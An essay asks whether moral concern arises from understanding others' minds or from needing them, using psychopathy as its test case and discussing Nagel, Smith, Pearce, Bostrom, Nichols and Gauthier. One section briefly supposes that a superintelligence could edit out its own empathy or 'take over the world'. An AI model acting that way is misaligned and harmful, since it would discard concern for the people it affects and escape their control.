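# Whether moral concern comes from seeing others' minds or from needing others, and what sociopathy shows

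## The question and the terms it needs

Moral concern is care for another being's welfare for that being's own sake. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about where it comes from. One view is that it comes from seeing other minds, because understanding how things look and feel to another person makes someone care how things go for them. A rival view is that it comes from needing others, so that people care about those they depend on, those they love, or those whose suffering also hurts them. Psychopathy, a cluster of traits often called sociopathy, bears on the dispute because some people with these traits seem to understand others well but care about them very little or not at all.

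Kiehl (2014), in *Face-to-Face With a Psychopath*, describes one such man, a prisoner he interviewed in a Canadian treatment programme for violent offenders. On his first morning there, the man, known as "Shock Richie", walked naked past the other inmates and twice round the exercise track in the rain. He told Kiehl that inmates test any newcomer who doesn't unsettle them at once, and that even the big ones get nervous about someone they can't predict. During the interview he slammed the alarm button, then told the guards who came running that he had knocked it while taking off his coat, and they left. He also recalled a highway trooper stopping him while the body of a woman he had killed was in the boot of his car. He stayed calm and passed the sobriety test, and the trooper pointed out a side road for him. Later he killed his brother, who had taken him in after prison, and gave the police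 the names of about a dozen possible suspects. He said he had never been close to anyone and had no need for friends.

Most of this is Richie's own account, and he had announced that he meant to shock. He also misjudged people: a woman he planned to kill noticed the smell of his brother's body and escaped through a window. But Kiehl himself watched the trick with the alarm, which worked because Richie knew what the guards would believe. If understanding others produced concern for them, Richie should have felt some concern. Someone who holds that concern comes from need would point instead to his remark about friends.

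### Moral concern and its lookalikes

A person has moral concern when another's welfare motivates her for the other's sake, and still does so when she has nothing to gain. *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* defines altruistic concern in nearly the same way, as a desire that others fare well for their own sake.

Moral judgement, unlike moral concern, is the ability to tell which acts are wrong. A person might judge correctly and be unmoved, as in the title of Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser's paper, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. Judgement also applies to matters that don't involve concern for others. *Empathy and moral motivation* points out that many moral rules deal with diet, sex, hygiene or honour and have no direct link to anyone's welfare. Concern is therefore only part of morality, though a central part.

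Kind words are weak evidence of concern. Kiehl and Buckholtz, in *Inside the Mind of a Psychopath* (2010), describe a prisoner who told an interviewer how he had kidnapped and raped a young woman, and then recommended "caring, communication and compassion" as the secret of a good relationship. Helpful acts are better evidence, but a waiter who brings water may be thinking of the tip. To find out whether he is acting from concern, one would have to remove the tip, the onlookers and any chance of a returned favour, and see whether he still brings the water. A failure to help doesn't show a lack of concern either, since a person can care a great deal and be too frightened or too poor to help.

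### One scene, several capacities

*Empathy is not so perfect!* explains perspective-taking through the example of a patient who receives a cancer diagnosis, and the same example can illustrate the related terms. A doctor tells a woman that she has cancer while her brother sits beside her. The tumour is small and treatable. Her brother understands this, but she stopped listening at the word "cancer" and thinks she is dying.

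When the brother works out that she holds this false belief, he is using *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to others. Psychologists also call it mentalizing or cognitive empathy. *Perspective-taking* is working out how the situation looks or feels to her. He can imagine himself in her chair, and he may then conclude that she wants survival statistics, because he would. Or he can imagine being her, with her two children to tell that evening. The two methods can give different results, and the first goes wrong where the two people differ.

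If the brother feels some of her fear because she is afraid, and knows that the fear is hers, he has *affective empathy*. Her small son, who starts to cry without knowing why, shows only emotional contagion, a term used in *What is Sympathy?* and many other works. If the brother becomes so upset that he mainly wants to leave the room, he is in personal distress, which *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* describes as an aversive state that leads to a self-oriented reaction.

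The nurse has sat through hundreds of these consultations and isn't frightened. She feels warmly towards the patient and wishes things would go better for her. This is *empathic concern*, and it need not match what the patient feels. *Empathy During Crises* makes the same point about sympathetic concern.

Another man in the corridor sells fake cures. He sees that the woman is terrified, guesses that she believes the doctors have given up on her, and pitches his product as the cure they won't tell her about. His theory of mind and perspective-taking work well. He has no empathic concern for her, and he may or may not feel a little of her fear.

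Empathic concern is a warm feeling for someone in need. Moral concern is broader, since people can also care about the welfare of others who are doing fine, or of others they will never picture individually. *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* reports the psychologist Paul Bloom's observation that it sounds odd to speak of empathy for the millions of victims of malaria but normal to speak of concern for them.

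Researchers do not use these words consistently. For instance, "affective theory of mind" is the ability to work out what someone feels, and Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, warn against confusing it with affective empathy, which is feeling it. Measurement adds to the confusion. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a widely used questionnaire, has separate scales for perspective-taking, empathic concern, personal distress and a tendency to identify with fictional characters. People rate themselves, so a high perspective-taking score means that someone believes she takes others' perspectives. Finding out whether she gets them right requires a test.

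### What "needing others" can mean

The idea that concern grows out of need covers at least three claims, which differ on when the concern should stop. Suppose the brother spends the following months driving his sister to her treatments.

He may have an *instrumental need* for her, as a means of paying his rent. People also need others in this way for help, trade, protection or reputation. If his care comes from this need, it should fade when she runs out of money or when someone else offers him a room, and it should never extend to people who can do nothing for him.

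He may have an *affiliative need*, meaning that he wants closeness to her, or her approval, as an end in itself. If so, he will keep driving even when she has no money and is too ill to thank him. This kind of care depends on the relationship, so it could end with a bitter quarrel, and it gives him no reason to mind what happens to the stranger in the next bed.

Or the two may be subject to *coupling*, in which her bad state directly worsens his, so that relieving her relieves him. For example, her groans may be painful for him to hear. Here the stranger in the next bed does count, because her groans are just as painful whether or not he likes her or can use her. But he cares only as long as he is exposed to her distress, and earplugs would relieve him without easing her pain.

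The blog post *psychopaths society and morality* (2019) quotes an essay that states the coupling idea bluntly. The essayist writes that distress at another's pain is sharp, unpleasant and personal, and that caring about what happens to you rests on "the fact I care about what happens to me". The essayist calls this a paradox, and it is a difficulty for anyone who wants to derive concern from need. A brother who helps his sister only for the rent, the company or the quiet does not have moral concern as defined above, since he isn't moved for her sake. So the needs view has to explain where concern comes from rather than equate it with need. It has to claim that creatures who need one another come to care in a way that outlasts the need.

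### Sociopathy, psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder

"Sociopathy" is the popular word, but researchers mostly study psychopathy. Neither is a separate diagnosis in the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The DSM diagnosis is antisocial personality disorder, which centres on a lasting disregard for others and which clinicians diagnose only in adults. The fifth edition (DSM-5) also contains an alternative model that treats psychopathy as a variant of this disorder. Under this model, the disorder requires six of seven traits (manipulativeness, deceitfulness, callousness, hostility, irresponsibility, impulsivity and risk-taking), and the psychopathic variant adds low anxiety, low social withdrawal and a strong wish for attention (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022, *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community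 sample of Spanish adults*).

Writers often use the terms interchangeably. *Violence Under Control* (2025), for example, calls antisocial personality disorder the scientific name for psychopathy, but Kiehl and Buckholtz estimate that only one in five people with the disorder is a psychopath. The difference matters for a question about moral concern, because a person can fight and steal often out of poor self-control and still care about his children.

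The standard measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare built it from the case portraits in Hervey Cleckley's *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). According to Discover's *Into the Mind of a Psychopath*, he cut a list of 100 items to 22 and then to 20. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case files, and scores each item 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30. Shock Richie scored in the 99th percentile.

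Outside North America, many researchers use a cutoff of 25, and some go lower. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* included participants who scored 20 or above, because German prisoners score lower on average. Among the 35 male prisoners in *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, one scored at least 30 and four others scored at least 25. Researchers in one country may therefore label people "psychopaths" whom researchers elsewhere would put in the comparison group.

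The PCL-R items fall into two broad groups. The interpersonal-affective traits include superficial charm, manipulation, callousness, shallow feeling and absence of remorse. The impulsive-antisocial traits include irresponsibility, poor control of behaviour and a varied criminal record. Most questionnaires, which people fill in about themselves, keep some version of this division but draw it differently. The right-hand column gives the part of each instrument that comes closest to a lack of concern.

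| Instrument | Parts | Nearest to lack of concern |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-R (clinician's rating) | interpersonal, affective, lifestyle, antisocial | affective |
| Self-Report Psychopathy Scale | interpersonal, affective, lifestyle, antisocial | affective |
| Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale | primary, secondary | primary |
| Psychopathic Personality Inventory | fearless dominance, self-centred impulsivity, coldheartedness | coldheartedness |
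| Triarchic Psychopathy Measure | boldness, meanness, disinhibition | meanness |
| Youth Psychopathic Traits Inventory | grandiose-manipulative, affective, impulsive-irresponsible | affective |

For children, researchers use the term "callous-unemotional traits". Song and colleagues estimate that 25 to 50% of children with conduct disorders have these traits.

Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on how it is measured and in whom. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults and estimated the prevalence at 4.5%, but rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%. The estimate was 1.2% with the PCL-R or its short version and 5.4% with other instruments. It was 1.9% in community samples, 8.1% among university students and 12.9% among employees of certain organisations, though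 the figure for employees rests on three studies with a total of 668 people. The rate was 7.9% in men and 2.9% in women. The later Spanish survey, which applied six definitions to the personality scores of 682 adults, put clinical psychopathy at around 0.55% and found no significant difference between the sexes. In the North American prison samples behind the PCL-R manual, 15.7% of men and 10.3% of women scored 30 or higher. Most researchers now treat the traits as a matter of degree, so any percentage depends on where the cutoff is set. There are deeper doubts about whether psychopathy is one condition.

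### The form of the argument

The argument from sociopathy is short:

1. Some people with psychopathy can take other people's perspectives.
2. These people have no moral concern for those whose perspectives they take.
3. So perspective-taking is not sufficient for moral concern.

If perspective-taking is sufficient for concern, everyone who has it has concern, so one real exception refutes the claim. The argument is valid, so any dispute has to be about the premises. Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* that many researchers accept premise 1, but that recent meta-analyses have found deficits in understanding as well as in feeling. However, meta-analyses report averages, and premise 1 is only about *some* people. A group can do somewhat worse than others on average and still contain excellent mind-readers. Premise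 2 is also too loose, because rating scales show that a person has less concern than most, not that they have none. A careful version of the argument would be that some people are very skilled at taking perspectives but have far less concern than that skill should bring.

Even if both premises are true, perspective-taking may still be *necessary*, meaning that nobody has concern without it. A car needs petrol to run, even though petrol alone is not enough. The counterexample to necessity would be a person who is bad at working out what others think and feel but still cares what happens to them. *Autism, Morality and Empathy* starts from the question of why autistic people have a sense of morality and psychopathic people do not, if both have trouble with empathy.

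Psychologists call a case in which one capacity is present and another absent a *dissociation*. A single dissociation does not establish that the two capacities are separate, because they might be linked, with concern the more fragile and so the first to fail. A double dissociation, with one group that understands others without caring about them and another that cares without understanding, would rule out that explanation.

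The argument also doesn't establish that concern comes from need. It leaves open what produces concern, and the candidates include affective empathy, fear, attention and attachment. Psychopathy makes these hard to separate because they tend to be missing together. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* (Campos, Rocha and Barbosa, 2023) lists both deficient empathy and a lack of affiliative capacity under "meanness", so a high scorer on that scale is likely to lack both because of how the scale defines the trait.

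The same form of argument also works against part of the needs view. Richie needed people instrumentally. He lived off the women who worked for him, and he was living in his brother's house when he killed him. If his story is true, neither understanding people nor needing them as means is sufficient for concern. A better attempt to trace concern to need would start from attachment or coupling, and would have to find concern where these are present as well as indifference where they are absent.

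## Arguments that understanding another's point of view produces concern

The claim that understanding others produces concern for them can be about reasons or about motives. It may mean that anyone who understands another's suffering has a reason to relieve it and makes a mistake if he does nothing, or that understanding will move him to help. A callous man who understands his victims would disprove the claim about motives but not the claim about reasons, because people often ignore reasons they have.

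### Nagel: one person among others

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel focused mainly on reasons. According to *Nagel's Internalism*, he defined pure altruism as the direct influence of one person's interest on another's actions, simply because that interest itself gives the other a reason to act. Altruism in this sense requires neither sacrifice nor warm feeling.

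Before he turns to altruism, Nagel spends several chapters on prudence. Someone who will have toothache on Friday has a reason to see a dentist on Wednesday, even if Friday's pain leaves him cold today. To ignore it, he would have to treat the present as more real than other times. Nagel thinks that ignoring other people's pain involves a similar mistake about persons. Suppose Anna and Ben have both burned their hands:

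1. Anna judges that she has a reason to stop her pain. To accept this is to accept a justification for wanting the pain to stop, so the judgement has some power to move her.
2. Anna is one person among others who are equally real. So whatever she judges about herself as "I", she must also be able to judge about Anna seen from outside, as one of the people in the room.
3. The outside judgement must have the same content as the inside one, including its power to move whoever makes it.
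4. If Anna's reason were only that the pain is *hers*, the outside judgement would lose that power, because seen from outside she is just one of the people there.
5. So her reason must be one that doesn't mention her. Her pain is something that anyone has reason to want stopped.
6. The same goes for Ben's pain, so Anna has a reason to help him.

Philosophers call a reason "agent-relative" if stating it requires referring to the person who has it, and "agent-neutral" otherwise. As the philosopher Christine Korsgaard sums up the result, if something is good for me, I must regard it as good absolutely that I should have it. On Nagel's view, someone who accepts reasons to relieve her own pain but none to relieve other people's is behaving as if she were the only real person.

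The argument assumes that the outside judgement must move whoever makes it, which is doubtful. An egoist can judge that each person has a reason to look after himself. She means the same thing by this whether she is thinking of Anna or of Ben, and she believes that both are real. But she isn't moved by Ben's reasons, and it isn't clear what mistake she has made. William Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, reports that the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon refuted the argument in 1974 and that Nagel then abandoned it. Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, argues that any argument of this kind must fail.

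Thomas, writing in an undergraduate philosophy journal, tries to rescue the conclusion. He imagines an impersonal, all-knowing being that controls everyone's actions. It knows everything about the experience of two people, A and B, including that A feels like A and B feels like B, and it has no reason to make A's body serve A rather than B. Now suppose that it enters A's mind and thinks "I am A". Thomas concludes that it has learned nothing and gained no new reason to put A first, because it already knew that A has the experience of being A.

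Even if this argument works, it establishes impartiality, not concern. Thomas himself says that the being treats everyone's interests alike only because it has no reason to do otherwise, and that nothing so far commits it to promoting anyone's interests. It would be just as impartial if it let both A and B starve.

Nagel later made a weaker claim. In *The limits of objectivity*, lectures from 1979, he describes a man in hospital with severe burns. The man sees why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour one. But he asks how the neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want anything. Nagel calls the question crazy. He claims that nobody can find the man's view credible on reflection, not that the man contradicts himself.

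Another of his arguments, as Oxford University Press summarises it, starts from resentment. A person who is harmed thoughtlessly will almost certainly resent it, and resentment implies that whoever did the harm had a reason not to. By consistency, the same reason applies to everyone, including the person who resents the harm. But a man like Shock Richie could be furious at being hurt without thinking that his attacker had any reason not to hurt him.

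These later arguments appeal to reactions that caring people already have. They may still be right that we have reason to care about others. If so, the callous man is making a mistake, but the arguments don't explain why most people don't make it.

### Smith: changing places in imagination

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), the Scottish philosopher and economist Adam Smith argued that fellow feeling comes from imagining ourselves in another person's place, since we can't directly experience what other people feel. When a man is on the rack, onlookers can only imagine suffering as he does, and this gives them a fainter version of what he feels.

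Smith says that to share a father's grief for his only son, I should ask how I would feel if I were really that father, with his character, rather than how I would feel if I lost a son myself. In the same way, the brother would have to imagine being his sister, rather than imagine himself in her chair. Imagination can even produce a feeling that the other person lacks, as when someone pities a madman who is laughing and singing.

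However, Smith didn't think that imagination creates concern out of nothing, and his book opens by claiming that human nature contains principles that interest people in the fortunes of others. He also thought that sympathy was weak. In his best-known example, a humane European hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man makes some melancholy remarks and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake if he knew he would lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save the finger. Smith attributes this horror to conscience, an imagined impartial spectator who tells the man that he is no more important than anyone else.

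Smith's account includes more than changing places with others in imagination. It also includes an interest in others, feelings that respond to what one imagines, and a conscience that people heed. A person whose feelings don't respond to the imagined pain could change places perfectly well but would gain only information.

### Gray: seeing a mind that can suffer

In a 2007 study, the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had more than 2,000 people compare 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a robot, a dead woman and God, on 18 mental capacities. The ratings fell along two dimensions: *experience*, the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and *agency*, the capacity to plan, remember and control oneself. People rated a baby high in experience and low in agency, and God the reverse. The more experience they saw in a character, the more they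 wanted to avoid harming it. The more agency they saw, the more they thought it deserved punishment for wrongdoing.

In a 2012 essay, Gray, Liane Young and Adam Waytz argued that mind perception is the essence of moral judgement. On their theory, people compare an act with a template that has two roles, an agent who intends harm and a "patient" who suffers it. The more closely the act seems to fit, the more immoral it looks.

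If the theory is right, people have to see a mind that can suffer before they will see a wrong. Concern plausibly has a similar requirement, since nobody can be moved by pain he doesn't believe in. But seeing such a mind may not be enough to produce concern. The survey compares characters, so it shows that people would rather spare a baby than a robot, but not whether two people who see the same capacity for pain in a baby will care about it equally. Caring about a creature could also lead people to see more feeling in it. And a person can use the template to identify the victim and the culprit correctly without minding that he is the culprit.

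### Pearce: a mind with access to every point of view

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the British philosopher David Pearce (2012) makes a much bolder claim about motives. He starts with an apparent counterexample, sociopaths who score highly on IQ tests, know that their victims suffer, and don't care. His reply is about a hypothetical mind he calls a full-spectrum superintelligence, which understands both the physical facts about the world and what every experience in it is like.

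His argument goes roughly as follows. Understanding comes in degrees, and a mind that can predict someone's screams without grasping what agony is like understands only part of what is happening. Agony is inherently bad for whoever feels it, so no mind could grasp it fully and remain indifferent. No one's experience is more real than anyone else's. The sense that one's own comes first is an illusion, which natural selection favoured because it helped genes spread. A mind that had all the facts and was free of this illusion would therefore weigh every point of view impartially.

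Pearce defended this view in comments on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, which appear in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014). He was responding to the forum's *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), which used a woman named Jane choosing a hamburger as an example of rational choice. Pearce objected that Jane ignores a cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat cut. His own model of rationality is Jill, who weighs the preferences of everyone affected. He denied that this presupposes objective moral truths. He wrote that Jill can't feel now what it would be like to be destitute in old age, but she would still be irrational to raid her pension.

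This is Nagel's comparison with prudence again, and it is weak here because Jane will never be the cow, whereas Jill will one day be the pensioner. Pearce believes that ordinary ideas about personal identity are false, which would make the two cases more alike. But then the argument depends on a theory of personal identity, and a person could understand the cow very well without accepting that theory.

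In another version, both women own slaves, and both know that the slaves want freedom more than their owners want comfort. Jill frees hers. Jane keeps hers, because she feels her own preference directly and only knows about theirs. Pearce presents Jane as irrational, but she also has true beliefs about what others want and isn't moved by them. His argument therefore needs more than knowledge, and he turns to mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which, as he describes it, a person who sees you cut yourself is liable to feel a stab of pain as sharp as yours. Someone who felt everybody's pain in this way couldn't hurt people wantonly, because it would be like hurting herself.

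Pearce's example combines this coupling with perspective-taking, but either can exist without the other. A being could know exactly what everyone feels and feel none of it, and nothing in that description gives it a motive to avoid harming them. A being that felt a stab of pain whenever anyone nearby got cut, without knowing why, would soon learn to keep knives away from people, even though it didn't understand them at all. In Pearce's example, then, the shared pain prevents the harm.

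But a being that shares others' pain could also stop itself from feeling that pain, and Pearce himself describes a way to do this. He imagines a person whom experimenters have conditioned to adore paperclips, and argues that cutting the links between the emotional parts of this person's brain and the cortex would take the emotion out of his thoughts of paperclips. A superintelligence that could edit itself might do the same to its thoughts of other people's pain.

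Pearce could answer that it would then no longer understand the pain, because grasping agony and being disturbed by it are the same thing. But this is the claim in dispute, and whether it is true may depend on how a mind works. When the blog Qualia Computing reprinted the passage as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, a reader, G Gordon Worley III, objected that humans seem to model other people with the same machinery they use for themselves, and that a superintelligence might not. He saw no reason to expect empathy without that shared machinery. (Programmers can choose whether to build it in, as they have done in simulated agents.) The reply on the blog was that a mind without it might well take over the world but wouldn't count as full-spectrum. That makes the claim true by definition, and leaves open whether a very intelligent mind would care about anyone.

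### Hume, Bostrom and the torturer

The standard objection to all such arguments comes from David Hume, who held that belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. A man's friend and his kidnapper may both believe that he is desperately thirsty, but the friend brings him water while the kidnapper uses his thirst to demand a ransom. Hume emphasized that people catch one another's feelings, but he argued that knowing about a feeling doesn't by itself determine what anyone will do about it.

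Nagel answered that seeing a reason to help may come before the desire to help. Someone who helps because she sees a reason to can truly say that she wanted to, but her wanting may consist only in acting on that reason. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why the friend brings water and the kidnapper doesn't when both know the same thing. Hume's explanation is that they want different things.

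Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, extends the point to artificial minds. His *orthogonality thesis* is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. For example, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis fits well with Hume's theory but doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, a strong enough desire could override them, or a highly intelligent agent might never acquire them. An artificial system might also be so alien that it has nothing resembling beliefs and desires.

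Pearce and Bostrom disagree partly because they define intelligence differently. For Bostrom, it is roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he allows that an agent could have plenty of it and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. Pearce wouldn't call that agent superintelligent. But skill at prediction would presumably include predicting how people feel, so if Bostrom is right, an agent that is excellent at this could have any goal. His thesis is only about which minds are possible, though, so understanding might still reliably produce concern in human beings.

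A torturer is a harder case for this view, because he uses his understanding of his victim to hurt her. He has to work out what she in particular dreads and when she is about to break. Pearce argues that someone who enjoys watching creatures squirm misunderstands what he sees, because panic isn't enjoyable and his own pleasure distorts his picture of it. Pearce compares him to someone who finds everything funny, even his own child drowning, because an electrode is stimulating his brain.

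This confuses what the torturer feels with what he believes his victim feels. He enjoys her panic because he knows how terrible it is for her, and he would be disappointed to find out that she was acting. He is also not the solipsist of Nagel's argument, since his pleasure depends on her being as real as he is.

### Is the psychopath's understanding shallow?

Defenders can reply that psychopaths understand others only superficially. Pearce compares their position to ours with bats. A scientist can learn everything about how echolocation works and still not know what it is like for the bat. In the same way, a psychopath might know that his victim is terrified, and predict what she will do, without knowing what terror is like. This suggestion has some plausibility, because someone who has hardly ever felt fear may know about it much as a colour-blind person knows about red.

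The defence can become circular. Pearce writes that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it". If being undisturbed is the only evidence of not understanding, no case could count against the view, because a callous person would be judged not to have understood others deeply enough, however well he read them.

To avoid this, a defender would have to define deep understanding in advance and measure it without looking at whether the person cares. The defender could use difficult tests of how well people predict others' feelings. Someone who understands humiliation only superficially should make mistakes about it in unfamiliar situations, such as misjudging which of two remarks will hurt more or how long the hurt will last. If he makes these mistakes because he lacks the feeling himself, they should cluster around the feelings he lacks. If he does as well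 on these tests as people who care, the defender should admit that the theory has failed.

The defender also needs evidence that deepening someone's understanding of others increases his concern for them, which experimenters look for when they instruct people to take another's perspective. A correlation between depth of understanding and concern wouldn't be enough, because people pay more attention to those they care about and so come to understand them better.

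The defender should avoid measuring depth of understanding by whether a person's own body reacts to another's pain, because that measures affective empathy. If deep understanding means feeling some of the pain, then the defender has accepted that working out how things feel to someone is not enough to produce concern, and has adopted a theory of shared feeling.

### Nichols: a little mind-reading and a separate mechanism

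The philosopher Shaun Nichols, in *Mindreading and the Core Architecture of Moral Psychology*, proposes that concern requires only a little understanding of minds. His subject is altruistic motivation, and his central cases are comforting and helping someone in distress.

Nichols first argues against explaining these cases by emotional contagion alone. If another person's cries were merely unpleasant, like bad music from a stereo, leaving the room would be as good as helping. But people often help when they could easily leave. In a 1974 experiment by Clark and Word, people on their way out of a study passed a room in which a man cried out and pretended to collapse from an electric shock. Everyone offered help when he was no longer touching the equipment, and more than 90% did when he still was, even though helping could have put them in danger. Nichols also imagines aliens who find human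 moans unpleasant but don't realise that humans have minds. They might stop the moaning, but it would be odd to call them altruistic.

He therefore thinks that a helper must at least be able to attribute distress to someone, but need not be able to imagine being that person or even realise that others may think and feel differently from her. The attribution activates what Nichols calls the *Concern Mechanism*, a separate emotional system, which produces a feeling that motivates her to help. On this account, walking away brings so little relief because she still believes that the man is in pain even when she can no longer hear his cries.

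Nichols's best evidence comes from toddlers. In a study he cites, children showed concern in 9% of the everyday cases of distress their mothers recorded at 13 to 15 months, and in 25% at 23 to 25 months. Yet children usually fail the standard test of false belief until they are about four. In that test, a puppet called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a box, his mother moves it while he is out, and the child has to say where Maxi will look for it. Toddlers' attempts at comfort show the same limits. One 13-month-old offered a sad adult his own favourite doll. He was wrong about what would comfort an adult, but he had noticed that the adult was sad and tried to help.

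Nichols finds a similar pattern in autistic children, some of whom comforted a parent in pain despite difficulty with perspective-taking, and the opposite pattern in psychopathic adults. His evidence on psychopathic adults comes from a small number of tests from the 1990s. The evidence from toddlers is also less secure than it was. In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds look longer when someone acts against her own false belief, which suggests that they may keep track of beliefs well before they can answer questions about Maxi. Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating results of this kind. Even if infants can keep track of beliefs, they may not use that ability when they hand over a doll.

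If Nichols is right, perspective-taking can still make concern more effective. It would let the child realize that an adult doesn't want a doll, and it might allow the Concern Mechanism to respond to distress that nobody has expressed openly. But it could not replace the mechanism. Someone with a weak Concern Mechanism could get better at judging other people's feelings without caring more about them.

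Nichols leaves open what the mechanism produces. It may be a distinct emotion of sympathy, which need not resemble what the sufferer feels, or a second-hand distress that comes from thinking about the sufferer's pain. If it is distress, a milder form of the earplugs problem remains, because a pill that made the helper forget the pain would relieve her as well as helping would. Nichols also does not explain in any detail why human beings have this mechanism, or why it responds more strongly to some people than to others.

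## Arguments that concern grows out of needing others

Theories that start from need offer an answer to both questions that Nichols leaves open. On these theories, people care about others because their own lives go badly without them, and they care most about those they depend on most. But dependence could produce this concern through a person's calculations today, through her childhood, or through the lives of her distant ancestors, and these are very different theories.

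### Hobbes and Gauthier: other people as partners

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government would live in fear of one another, since even a weak man can kill a strong one by trickery or with help. His "laws of nature" are rules of conduct, such as seeking peace and keeping agreements. Eggers (2017) explains in *Applied ethics* that these rules bind people because they must follow them to achieve goals they already have, above all staying alive. On this view, people leave their neighbours alone because they need their neighbours to do the same.

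The philosopher David Gauthier developed a modern version of this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In an earlier lecture, *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), he disagrees with Nagel and treats reasons as agent-relative. He therefore can't derive morality the way Nagel does, and he looks for it in what people can gain from one another.

Gauthier thinks that egoism works well enough when a person's surroundings don't respond to her choices, but causes problems when two people each have to adapt to what the other will do. Suppose two farmers could each save their whole crop with the other's help. One field ripens this week and the other next week. Once the first farmer has his crop in, he does better by staying at home than by helping the second. The second farmer foresees this and refuses to help him, so both lose part of their crops. Both would do better if they reliably kept agreements with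 others who did the same, and could recognise each other as such people. Gauthier concludes that a rational person would choose to become someone who keeps agreements in this way, even when breaking one would benefit her.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier deliberately assumes that the parties to the contract take no interest in one another's interests, so that even a person without fellow feeling would have a reason to be moral. He also distrusted fellow feeling because it can lead people to put up with arrangements that exploit them.

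If the argument works, someone with no moral concern has a reason to treat the people he needs decently, but it doesn't follow that he will come to care about them. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood objects that a person who broke Gauthier's rules could be angry with himself for being irrational, but would have no reason to feel guilty. Jean Hampton doubted that the rules would even secure decent behaviour, because people who valued one another only for the benefits of cooperation would probably break their agreements. Gauthier does describe a "liberal individual" whose feelings have been shaped by a life of fair cooperation, but this is a psychological claim that his argument about rational choice doesn't support.

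### Hume: creatures who cannot hit back

Agreements of this kind protect only those with power, which Eggers identifies as the crucial condition. A being must be able to harm the others, or to benefit them in ways they couldn't easily manage without it. Small children, severely disabled people, animals and future generations may all fail to meet this condition. Philosophers have suggested ways to include some of them. Healthy people might agree to insure one another against disability, and a dog owner might refuse to cooperate with anyone who won't promise to spare his dog. But the healthy have little reason to share the costs equally with people who are already disabled, and the dog is safe only while someone with bargaining power cares about it.

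In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined us living among rational creatures so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thought that we wouldn't owe them justice, and that they would own things only for as long as we let them, but that we would still have a duty of humanity to treat them gently. In a passage that Annette Baier discusses in *Hume on Resentment*, he calls our "compassion and kindness the only check" on what we would do to them.

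On this view, justice depends on a rough balance of power and compassion doesn't, so compassion must come from somewhere else. Hume didn't think compassion was a strong check. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over the people they called Indians had tempted them to throw off every restraint of justice, and even of humanity. Still, the case of creatures much weaker than us is a good test of what moves someone, since a man who behaves well only because he needs people has no reason to treat such creatures well.

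### The stake model

Biologists ask when natural selection would favour helping, whatever the helper's motives. In 2005, the biologist Gilbert Roberts proposed that it can do so when the helper has a *stake* in the recipient, meaning that the helper's own success depends on how the recipient does. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) gives the example of a tree that shades the creatures underneath it. They benefit from protecting the tree, even though it grows its leaves for its own benefit and never notices their help. Reciprocity, by contrast, requires the recipient to notice the help and return it.

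Helping pays when

s × b > c

where b is the benefit to the one who gets help, c is the cost to the helper, and s is the helper's stake, meaning the share of the other's benefit that comes back to the helper. Suppose that the help is worth 3 to the other and costs the helper 1. The helper gets back 3s, so helping pays when s is greater than one third.

| Stake (s) | What comes back (s × 3) | Gain or loss after the cost of 1 |
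|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | +2 |

The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule for helping relatives. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* gives that rule with genetic relatedness in place of s. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half and first cousins one eighth, so with these numbers selection would favour helping a sister but not a cousin. It would favour helping a hunting partner with a stake of one half as much as helping a sister.

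Nothing in the condition mentions understanding. The creatures under the tree can have a stake in it although it has no mind at all.

### Foraging together

Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, use the stake model to explain why humans help one another much more than other apes do. According to their *interdependence hypothesis*, our ancestors came to depend on food that they could get only together, first by scavenging large carcasses and later by hunting and gathering in small parties. They therefore had a reason to keep their future partners alive. People also chose their partners, and they avoided those who hogged the meat or let others do the work. In a second step, competition between groups extended this dependence to the whole group, and groups developed shared norms and institutions.

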